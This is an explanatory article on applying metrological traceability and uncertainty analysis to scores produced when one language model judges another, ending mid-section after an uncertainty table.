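# Traceability chains for AI evaluation when models judge other models

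## What traceability means, and how models came to grade models

Metrological traceability makes measurements taken in different places comparable. A kilogram of rice in Leeds is the same amount as a kilogram of rice in Osaka because both shop scales are linked, through a documented series of comparisons, to the same reference. Specialists in metrology, the science of measurement, have been building such chains for well over a century. Language models have only recently been used for measurement. Developers now routinely have one model grade another's answers, publish the grades as test results, and train new models on them. The grading model is called the judge, and the model or system under evaluation is called the candidate.

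*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of using a model to grade models. The team put 80 two-part questions to a range of models and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, mark every answer out of ten. LLaMA-13B, which had been trained only on bulk text, averaged 2.61 over its 160 answers. Vicuna-13B, which the same team had made by training LLaMA-13B further on chatbot conversations, averaged 6.39. Most of the questions have no answer key, and a different judge might have spread its marks differently. This leaves open the question of what, outside the models, the 6.39 can be traced to.

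### The definition

Metrologists have a standard way to ask that question. Under the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a measurement result has *metrological traceability* if it can be related to a reference through "a documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which adds to the uncertainty. The reference may be the practical realisation of a unit, a measurement procedure, or a measurement standard such as a weight of known mass. The uncertainty is the doubt that remains, after measuring, about the true value of the measurand, the property one intends to measure.

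Calibration has a precise meaning here. Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021), in *Metrological Traceability*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe it as an operation in two steps. The first step compares the readings of an instrument with the known values of standards and establishes how the two relate, doubts included. The second uses that relation to turn a later reading into a result. If a kitchen scale shows 1,020 grams under a weight known to be 1,000, the cook has done the first step; subtracting 20 grams from the next reading near that mark is the second. JCGM applies a similar test to comparisons between two standards, which count as calibrations if they serve to check and, where necessary, correct the value and uncertainty of one of them. (Machine learning has another use for the word, for the match between a model's stated confidence and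 how often it is right. That is a separate matter.)

"Traceability" also has a looser everyday sense, the recorded history of an item, as when a supermarket traces a lettuce to a farm. JCGM recommends the full term, "metrological traceability", wherever the two might be confused. The difference matters for AI evaluation because a careful log of prompts, model versions and timestamps provides traceability only in the everyday sense. Someone else can use the log to repeat the grading, but not to establish whether the grades are right.

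### From the Planck constant to a shop scale

Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed numerical value of the Planck constant. Before that, it was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder. Davidson, Potgieter and Gabelaia (2026), of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describe how ordinary weights are traced back to the new definition. About 15 national institutes have experiments, at various stages of maturity, that realise it. Some use a Kibble balance, which holds up a mass with a measured electromagnetic force; others calculate the mass of a silicon sphere from the number of atoms in it.

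The experiments disagree slightly, so the chain starts from an agreed value. According to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures' *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026), the average of the last three comparisons would have put the old cylinder 15 micrograms below one kilogram. The committee limits changes between rounds to 5 micrograms, and it settled on 12 micrograms below. This value has applied since 1 March 2026, with a standard uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 20 micrograms. Even the best reference in metrology is therefore partly a convention, although its method and uncertainty are published.

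BIPM calibrates the standards of national laboratories with a set of working standards, which it recalibrates once a year against standards that it uses less. Britain's national standard is a platinum-iridium cylinder called Kilogram 18, the basis of the country's mass scale. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) ranks the weights below the national standards in its recommendation *Weights of classes E1, E2, F1, F2, M1, M1–2, M2, M2–3* (2004). Class E1 weights connect to the national standard. Class E2 weights are used to calibrate class F1, F1 to calibrate F2, and so on down through M1 and M2 to M3. Inspectors check shop scales with weights from the lower classes.

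Uncertainty grows at every rung, and Davidson and colleagues work through one calibration in full. A laboratory wants the mass of a 100-gram weight. It owns a standard weight whose certificate gives the mass to within ±0.05 milligrams at about 95% confidence, and it compares the two on a sensitive balance. The doubts, each expressed as one standard deviation, are these:

| Source of doubt | Standard uncertainty (mg) |
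|---|---|
| Drift of the standard since its calibration | 0.0289 |
| Calibration of the standard itself | 0.0250 |
| Buoyancy of the air | 0.0216 |
| Linearity of the balance | 0.0115 |
| Rounding of the readings | 0.0020 |
| Repeatability of the readings | 0.0001 |
| **Combined** | **0.0454** |

The laboratory combines them by adding the squares and taking the square root:

u = √(0.0289² + 0.0250² + 0.0216² + 0.0115² + 0.0020² + 0.0001²) = 0.0454 mg

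Doubling the result restores the 95% level and gives an uncertainty of about ±0.09 milligrams, compared with ±0.05 for the standard. Because squares are never negative, the new weight's uncertainty cannot be smaller than that of the weight that calibrated it. If the laboratory then used the new weight to calibrate a third, and every other entry stayed the same, the third would have an uncertainty of about ±0.12 milligrams. As a fraction of its mass, the 100-gram weight's standard uncertainty is already more than twenty times that of the consensus kilogram. The square-root rule also assumes that the separate errors are independent, and errors that tend to go in the same direction add up faster.

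The smallest entry in the table is for the balance's repeatability. The balance repeats its readings almost perfectly, but this barely reduces the final uncertainty, which comes from the standard, its drift and the air. Davidson and colleagues note that rereading a certificate does not lower the uncertainty printed on it. Similarly, a judge that returns the same verdict every time is repeatable, but it may be wrong every time. A shorter chain is a better remedy. Possolo and colleagues point out that small weights used to sit at the end of many successive comparisons, and that Kibble balances now let a laboratory or factory realise the unit of mass on site.

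### What a claim of traceability covers

Much of the NIST guide corrects misuses of the word "traceability". Only results can be traceable, not instruments, laboratories or organisations. A company that has its balance calibrated by NIST must still document the rest of the chain to make its weighings traceable. NIST also limits each calibration to the particular device at the time of the test and forbids customers to extend it to similar devices. Applied to AI, these rules make "validated judge" a doubtful phrase. A judge may have a good record on certain items under a certain prompt, but whether its next score is traceable depends on how that score was produced.

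Whoever provides a result is responsible for the claim that it is traceable, and must document the measurement and the chain behind it. The user is responsible for assessing whether the claim holds. NIST declines to certify other people's results because most of the work happens at their site, outside its control. The makers of a benchmark are in much the same position when a company runs it. They can publish the questions and the judge's prompt, but only the company knows what it ran.

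A traceable result can still be too uncertain to use, because the definition of traceability sets no limit on the size of the uncertainty. Legal metrology therefore adds its own requirements. Under the OIML recommendation, the error of a weight that an inspector uses to verify a scale may be at most a third of the error permitted for the scale. If a company reported a traceable pass rate for its model with an uncertainty of ten percentage points, the result could distinguish a strong model from a very weak one, but it could not rank two models three points apart.

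Possolo and colleagues extend traceability from quantities like mass to qualitative properties, which matters for AI because judges mostly give verdicts. A nominal property sorts things into unordered classes, as the four bases sort the positions on a strand of DNA. An ordinal property has an order but no meaningful differences or ratios. An example is Mohs hardness, which ranks minerals by which scratches which. Values of either kind can be traceable to a reference "recognized and accepted by the relevant community", though never to the International System of Units (SI). For Mohs hardness, the reference is a set of specimens from talc to diamond, which a geologist scratches against the mineral being tested. Values of qualitative properties can also be reported with uncertainty. For example, an analyst can report that the base at some position is adenine with 93% probability, guanine with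 4%, cytosine with 2% and thymine with 1%.

In the example from Possolo and colleagues that is closest to a pass rate, a technician examines 100 white blood cells and finds that 63 are neutrophils, a common type. They consider it trivial to call the 63 traceable to the number one. The important standard is the one that determines which cells count as neutrophils, for instance a varied collection of images with a description of the identifying features. Even with such a standard, the result should read 63 give or take 8, because another smear from the same patient would give a different count. A model's pass rate is the same kind of count, with correct answers in place of neutrophils, and the difficulty lies in the standard that determines which answers are correct.

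Metrologists have yet to agree on the vocabulary. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote between April and July 2026, has a new chapter on nominal properties. It reserves "measurement" for quantities, including ordinal ones, and uses "examination" for nominal properties, with separate entries for examination calibration, examination uncertainty and examination traceability. Under the draft, a mark out of ten would be a measurement and a pass-or-fail verdict would be an examination, whereas NIST calls both measurements. The difference matters little, since either way the verdict needs a reference, a comparison with it and a statement of doubt. Metrologists have also begun to look at AI. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) mention a workshop in November 2025 that singled out uncertainty in AI classification and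 examination tasks as relevant to their work.

### Judges

GPT-4 tested Vicuna and LLaMA on the 80 questions that make up MT-Bench, and the study behind the benchmark named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Other groups were trying the same thing at the time, and Zheng and colleagues set out to examine it systematically. They did so because existing benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice or short-answer tests, could barely distinguish a chatbot tuned for conversation from its base model, even though people strongly preferred the chatbot. Asking people directly was slow and expensive, so they wanted to use GPT-4 instead.

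A judge can give its verdict as a score, as a pass or fail, or as a choice between two answers. A score, such as a mark out of ten, is quick to collect because the judge looks at each answer only once. But scores are ordinal, and averaging them assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 8 to 9, which the marks don't guarantee. Changing the judge may also shift the scores. Pass or fail suits tasks with a right answer and yields a count of passes. In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. This brings out small differences that separate scores can miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. With ten models, there are 45 pairs.

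Zheng and colleagues also describe "reference-guided" grading. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 cases. Some of these involved problems it could solve when asked separately, but the wrong answer in the prompt misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then put its solution in the grading prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. This made GPT-4 a better judge, but the "reference" was its own work, so it was not a reference in the metrological sense.

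The same study found other faults. The judges it tested are long obsolete, so the figures are useful mainly for showing the kinds of error judges can make. When the researchers reversed the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time and Anthropic's Claude-v1 only 24%. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, though the researchers warned that consistency need not mean accuracy. In another test, they took 23 answers that each contained a list and padded them with a reworded copy of that list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own about 25% more, but the data were too thin to establish that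 judges favour themselves.

The result that made the method popular contrasts with this. The team collected about 3,000 votes on pairs of MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. When neither side called a tie, GPT-4's choices agreed with the human ones 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63% on the first of the two questions in each pair, where two random judges would agree a third of the time. Agreement also depended on the candidates, ranging from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. An agreement rate therefore describes a judge together with a set of candidates, and the judge is least reliable when comparing a model with its slightly improved successor, which is when a developer needs it most.

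Zheng and colleagues trained a smaller LLaMA model on 3,000 selected conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 and, approximately, people prefer. The judge's 5.95 may be a fair reading if it is meant to measure how much people like the answers, but it is badly misleading if it is meant to measure knowledge.

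Since then, judges have been used in both testing and training. In testing, the judge grades a finished candidate and the grades go into a report. In training, a developer samples many answers from the candidate, the judge scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. In self-rewarded training, the judge is the model being trained. A bias does different damage in each use. For example, a judge that favors long answers will overrate a long-winded model in testing, and will make the candidate long-winded in training.

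### The simplest chain for a judged score

The shortest chain that could make a judged score traceable has three links:

candidate's score → judge → calibration set → reference

The judge corresponds to the balance. It grades the candidate's answers, and its verdicts add up to a score, which is an uncorrected reading. The calibration set consists of answers that have both a verdict from the judge and a label from the reference, such as the considered opinion of human experts. The first step of calibration is to compare the verdicts with the labels to see how the judge errs, and the second is to correct the candidate's score for those errors.

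Each link adds uncertainty, as in the table for the 100-gram weight. A different set of questions would have given the candidate a different score. The calibration set is finite, so it gives only a rough estimate of the judge's error rates. The human labellers disagree with one another. And the judge may err differently on the candidate's answers than on those in the calibration set, as the swing from 70% to nearly 100% agreement suggests. This last uncertainty is like the drift of a standard weight, the largest entry in that table, which the laboratory has to estimate because the certificate doesn't give it.

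MT-Bench had most of the parts of a traceability chain. The human votes could serve as a reference, and the answers on which both people and GPT-4 had voted could serve as a calibration set, which included answers from Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-13B. Zheng and colleagues used the comparison as evidence that GPT-4 was a reliable judge in general, but they did not use it to correct the scores, and they gave no uncertainty for the 6.39. People had only chosen between pairs of answers. Their votes strongly support the claim that Vicuna's answers are better than LLaMA's, because the two models are so far apart, but no person gave a mark out of ten, so the 6.39 remains a reading on GPT-4's own scale.

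## What an AI evaluation can be traced to

A chain of calibrations must end at a reference outside the judge. For language models, the four main references are programs that check the output, answer keys from experts, panels of human raters, and later outcomes for users. Each is accurate about a different property, so the choice depends on the measurand. A score traced to a precise reference is still useless if the reference measures the wrong property.

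### Choosing the measurand

Psychologists call the degree to which a test score supports claims about the property of interest *construct validity*. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 specialists kept 445 of those for full review. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, and the sample misses benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

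Of the 445 papers, 78% defined the property they set out to measure, but 48% of those definitions concerned contested notions such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from datasets already at hand, and another 27% took some. Just over half of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages also depend on human judgement. For the 46 papers that had two reviewers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

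One of the review's examples is AIME, a school mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its answer key is excellent, but the examiners chose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger ones. Another example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of such problems and doubt only its use as a measure of logical reasoning. The answer key connects the score to the share of these problems solved. Interpreting that share as a measure of reasoning requires a separate argument, which a better key would not provide.

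### Programs that check the output

Code is the easiest output to check without a judge. The evaluator runs the candidate's program on set inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. This establishes how the program behaves on those inputs, and anyone can repeat the check. It doesn't cover other inputs or properties the tests don't measure, such as security or readability. If the tests for a sorting function check only that the output is in order, a function that always returns an empty list will pass. Programmers can estimate the tests' error by inspecting a random sample of passes and failures, or by planting known faults in a correct program and counting how many the tests catch.

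A proof checker such as Lean is stricter, because it verifies that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This leaves very little doubt about the proof itself. AI agents have started to solve famous problems in a form that such programs can check. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem among those that agents have solved, and OpenAI published a formal proof with its solution.

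The remaining doubt is whether the formal statement correctly translates the ordinary mathematics. If its assumptions contradict one another, the checker will accept a proof of any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction. Specialists who did not write the statement can look for such mistakes by comparing it with the intended theorem and testing it on simple cases. Few tasks outside mathematics and software allow a reference this reliable.

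### Answer keys

When no program can decide what is correct, an expert can often write down the answer. Exact matching against an answer key was the most common scoring method in the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. Of those benchmarks, 81% used it at least in part, compared with 17% for model judges and 13% for human ratings.

Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer from a specialist. Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so the team considered having a model judge whether two formulas matched. They decided against it because the judge would add its own errors. Instead, they put specific numbers into the questions so that the answers would be numbers.

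The key still had mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working through the company's Codex agent software, at first appeared to have failed several more problems than it had. The team consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. With 50 problems, each wrong entry in the key takes two percentage points from a candidate that answered correctly. These errors matter more when the candidate is better. If a key is wrong on 4% of questions and the candidate on 2%, most of the apparent failures come from errors in the key.

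Questions can also be faulty. After the final runs, the team found two prompts that did not fully specify their conventions, and expanded the answer key to accept the agents' choices. The only problem no agent solved was to find the equation behind a given curve, and its solution involves some wordplay on the terms in the prompt.

Rechecking the questions where a strong candidate disagrees with the key is an efficient way to find errors, but it misses any question on which the expert and the candidate made the same mistake. To estimate the error rate of the whole key, somebody has to rework a random sample of questions, including those where everyone agrees.

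A key of final answers also omits how the candidate reached them, and it covers only work that ends in a short answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that in physics, the calculation that produces such an answer comes late, after someone has chosen a theory and found a good question to ask about it. If a system can predict the key without doing the task, a high score is little evidence that it can do the task.

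### Panels of human raters

For many tasks, such as rating the helpfulness of a reply, there is no answer apart from what people think. The reference is then a panel, and the usual estimate of its error comes from how often its members agree. Raw agreement is too flattering, because people who guess will sometimes guess alike. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Two raters who each pass 80% of answers at random will agree 68% of the time, and their kappa will be zero.

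Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference for judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench and found that a judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of the gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The raw figure also excludes pairs that people called ties. If kappa includes those pairs, they would lower it further.

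People agree well under good conditions. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three expert raters compared each of 1,994 model answers with a correct answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between two raters was 0.801. The raters had correct answers to compare against and had passed a trial that required 80% accuracy, so this figure describes trained people doing a well-defined task. Agreement can be far lower elsewhere. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 20 datasets with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for more than two raters. Alpha ranged from 0.01, for preferences between samples of synthetic speech, to 0.90.

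Han and colleagues compared 54 judges with the human figure. They first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 judges reached. Correlation alone is not enough, since a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low can still correlate almost perfectly with people. After a further test based on kappa, 27 judges remained. Four of them agreed with the human raters noticeably more than the raters agreed with one another. Han and colleagues leave open whether these judges are more reliable than people or merely oversimplify. Part of the effect may be arithmetic, since a judge that usually sides with the majority will disagree only with the dissenting rater.

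Human annotators sometimes disagree on the scores that AI judges are meant to match. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), three trained annotators scored 242 conversations between customers and automated telephone agents, using the same definitions as the judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The table below gives the annotators' average scores for one group of telecom conversations. The last column gives the range of the three scores divided by their mean, averaged over all six groups in the study.

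| Metric | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Relative spread, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal achieved despite speech-recognition errors | 0.061 | 0.273 | 0.134 | 0.77 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.318 | 4.875 | 2.030 | 0.46 |
| Confirmation precision (avoiding needless checks) | 0.482 | 0.833 | 0.624 | 0.27 |
| User experience | 0.230 | 0.257 | 0.238 | 0.15 |
| Turn efficiency | 0.930 | 0.872 | 0.909 | 0.14 |

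Singh and colleagues compared the judges with Annotator 1 alone. On recovery turns in this group, Annotator 1's score was about 6 times GPT-4.1's, while Annotator 2's was about 22 times GPT-4.1's. Correcting the judge cannot resolve that difference, because the annotators had not agreed on how to count a recovery turn.

All three annotators gave the telecom agents high safety scores, roughly 0.8 to 1.0, for avoiding unsafe irreversible actions, while Annotator 1's scores were four to six times those of the judges. The fault therefore probably lies with the judges or their instructions. However, these scores are averages over whole groups, and two annotators with the same average can still disagree about individual conversations.

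Agreement also cannot reveal an error that all the raters share. If everyone on a panel mistakes confidence for knowledge, kappa will be high even though the reference is wrong. Finding such errors requires a different kind of reference, such as an answer key or a later outcome.

### User outcomes

A company can also check what happens afterward, such as whether the customer's phone works again or whether the new code causes an outage. Outcomes are often closest to what the developer cares about, and nobody has to define a good answer in advance. But it's often hard to tell from an outcome why something worked. A customer may solve the problem alone after a useless conversation, and one who gives up silently can look like one who got help.

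The usual way to separate mixed causes is to assign users at random to two versions of the system and compare the groups, which also gives the sampling error of the difference. To catch silent failures, the company has to follow up with a random sample of users. Even then, some errors take too long to appear. A user may discover bad tax advice a year later, when the model that gave it is no longer in use. Few benchmarks have even a partial link to outcomes. Bean and colleagues found that 31% of the papers they sampled compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

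### Showing the judge the answer

Experts can write an answer key once but cannot read every new answer, so evaluators often use reference-guided grading, in which they ask the judge model whether a candidate's answer matches a reference answer in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4's own solutions as the reference answers. If the key instead comes from outside the judge model, the verdict can be traced to that key, provided that the judge uses it.

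The wording of the prompt affects how much a reference helps the judge model. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports only modest improvements from earlier prompts, which included a reference but gave little guidance on using it. The paper's own prompt, which has the judge choose the answer closer to the reference in quality and content, did clearly better. Another version has the judge choose the answer more similar to the reference in meaning and style. This could change the measurand, since a correct answer in an unusual style might lose.

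A judge may also override the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For each question they prepared two candidate answers, one to match each reference, and told the judge to grade only against the reference it was given. The right verdict was thus always clear. These are the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the wrong reference was an answer of the same type drawn at random from the same dataset:

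| Judge | Accuracy with the correct reference (%) | Accuracy with the wrong reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |

A judge that marked every answer incorrect would score 50% in the last column, and one that graded by the true answers and ignored the reference would score zero. Most of the errors came from judges rejecting answers that matched the incorrect reference.

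Lee and colleagues traced the cause to the judges' prior knowledge. When they replaced the original reference with a judge's own differing answer, the gap in accuracy almost vanished. Replacing a name with that of a famous person did more harm than using an obscure one. Larger models were not reliably better, and worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of model judges, which seems too strong given that GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points in the same test.

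A judge can sometimes correct the grading by overriding a wrong key. One that knew the physics might have saved Astra from the specialists' mistakes. But the verdict would then depend on the judge's knowledge, and the evaluator could no longer trace it to the key. A developer can check for this by swapping some references and seeing whether the verdicts change to match. Comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same answers shows whether it grades correctly in ordinary use. *No Free Labels* is one public source of human verdicts on whether model answers are correct, and its questions include accounting and finance.

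### When a model may replace a human rater

If the reference is a human panel, a natural question is whether a model could take one of the seats. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical rule. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and so does the model.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside and scores the model on each item by how well its label matches those of the other people. The person set aside gets a score in the same way. For categories, the score is the share of the others who chose the same label.
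3. The evaluator finds the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, ρ_f, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model, ρ_h. Ties count towards both.
4. A t-test then asks whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
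5. The evaluator repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. If the model wins against at least half of them, it may replace a human rater.

Suppose that on 100 items the model does better than one rater on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. Then ρ_f is 0.80 and ρ_h is 0.85. The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is the average difference in the person's favour (0.05), s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences (0.59) and n is 100. With the allowance for experts, t is −2.5 and the model wins. With the allowance for crowd workers, t is −0.8 and it does not. The same labels can therefore pass or fail depending on the raters' price. This makes sense for a budget, but in medicine one might want the rule to be strictest where the people are most expert. Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the model to beat more than half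 of the raters when the stakes are high.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of prompt. Success depended on the exact property. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for colour but struggled with shape.

The original test requires the same people to label every item, which was not the case in 11 of the 20 datasets in the study by Omar and colleagues. Their version drops this requirement. A computer repeatedly draws items from the dataset with three human labels each, replaces one label with the model's, and compares agreement before and after. The model passes if disagreement grows by less than 10%, allowing for sampling error. For example, if agreement among the humans is 0.60, agreement after the replacement must stay above 0.56.

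With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model could use the best of up to five kinds of prompt, they passed in 95. However, choosing the prompt afterwards gives a model extra chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on the dataset where people agreed most.

Omar and colleagues could compare the test with an independent answer key in one case, a set of photographs on which individual people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works on an easy task with a clear answer. A pass means much less where people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement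 fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

In both versions, the panel's judgment is final. Calderon and colleagues prove that, under the original rule, the ideal model for choosing categories always gives the majority's answer, even when the majority is wrong. A pass also only permits the substitution. Correcting a candidate's score requires the model's error rates as well.

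### Consistency as a substitute for labels

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, assess judges without human labels by checking whether their verdicts contradict one another. For each of 650 questions with six answers, every judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that must change to make the whole set a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

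The second measure is sound if the true order of the answers is consistent. In that case, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A must be wrong at least once, whichever answer is best. The number of changes needed to make the judge's verdicts consistent is therefore a lower bound on its errors. Feng and colleagues put the cost of a full run at under $7, compared with about $82,000 for the same work by people. Among 13 judges, the more consistent ones also made fewer errors on two benchmarks with established labels, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89.

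But a lower bound on a judge's errors can be zero even when the judge is often wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will never change its verdict when the answers are swapped, and will never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, yet it may be wrong half the time. The correlations between consistency and accuracy cannot rule this out for a particular judge. They come from models of very different ability, where the stronger ones are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, and Feng and colleagues needed labelled benchmarks to establish them. In their results, Qwen3-4B, a small model, was also more consistent than GPT-5-Chat on both easy and hard comparisons, but it is unlikely to be the more accurate judge.

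Feng and colleagues also argue that people are too inconsistent to serve as a gold standard. On hard comparisons, human verdicts changed in 33% of pairs when the order of the pair was reversed, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models. But different people judged the two orders, so the human figure includes disagreement between people, while the model's figure compares the model only with itself. The result is a fair reason for caution about relying on a single rater, but it does not show that one person is less consistent than one model.

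Other studies have found judges that were consistent but poor. Norman and colleagues ran judges repeatedly on the same items and found two that almost always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured answers in one position. Qwen 3 8B chose the same position about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Feng and colleagues' order test would catch this bias, which rerunning the judge does not reveal.

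A judge can also be stable because it misses substantive changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured how seven judges responded to superficial and substantive changes in texts. Judges that were highly stable under superficial changes scored 0.945 on that measure but only 0.319 on responding to real changes in content. They tended to detect when a claim had become broader, but largely missed when it had become more definite. Swapping the order of two answers would not reveal this failure.

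Agreement between different model judges does not show that their scores are right, because the judges may share the same tendencies. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but they did not match the average human score well. That mismatch is weaker evidence against the judges than it may look, since the average score of people who disagree is an uncertain target.

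Consistency checks are most useful for rejecting judges early. If a judge often reverses its verdicts when two answers swap positions, a developer can discard it before paying people to label any items. The developer still needs those labels to check a judge that passes.

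## Calibrating one judge against human labels

A developer can use human labels both to decide whether a judge is good enough and to correct its scores. The correction is simplest when the judge passes or fails each answer, because two numbers then describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. A developer who knows both can work out the candidate's accuracy from the judge's pass rate.

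### From pass rate to accuracy

Suppose a candidate answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 passes 540 of the right answers. If its specificity is 0.80, it fails 320 of the 400 wrong answers and passes the other 80. It therefore passes 620 answers, and a candidate with an accuracy of 60% gets a score of 62%. With true accuracy t, sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀, the pass rate is

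p = t·q₁ + (1 − t)(1 − q₀)

The developer observes p and wants t. Collecting the terms in t gives p = t(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀), and therefore

t = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, t is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60.

The formula comes from disease screening. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) and showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026).

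The raw score is only two points off here because the judge's mistakes nearly cancel: it wrongly fails 60 answers and wrongly passes 80. The same judge would give a candidate with 20% accuracy a score of 34%, and one with 90% accuracy a score of 83%. The errors cancel exactly at an accuracy of two thirds, and the score is too high below that point and too low above it. A real gain of ten points always shows up as seven, because the pass rate changes by q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each unit of accuracy. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers at the same rate.

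### The uncertainty of a corrected score

In practice the developer has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set. If the set contains m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones, the estimate of q₁ is the share of the m₁ that the judge passed, and the estimate of q₀ is the share of the m₀ that it failed. Rogan and Gladen's variance formula combines the errors in these estimates with the sampling error of the test itself, which has n answers:

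Var(t) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Suppose the judge passed 62% of 2,000 test answers, and the developer estimated its sensitivity from 200 good answers and its specificity from 200 bad ones. The doubts, each as one standard deviation in percentage points of accuracy, are these:

| Source of doubt | Standard uncertainty (points) | Share of variance |
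|---|---|---|
| 2,000 test answers | 1.55 | 29% |
| Specificity, from 200 bad answers | 1.62 | 31% |
| Sensitivity, from 200 good answers | 1.82 | 40% |
| **Combined** | **2.88** | |

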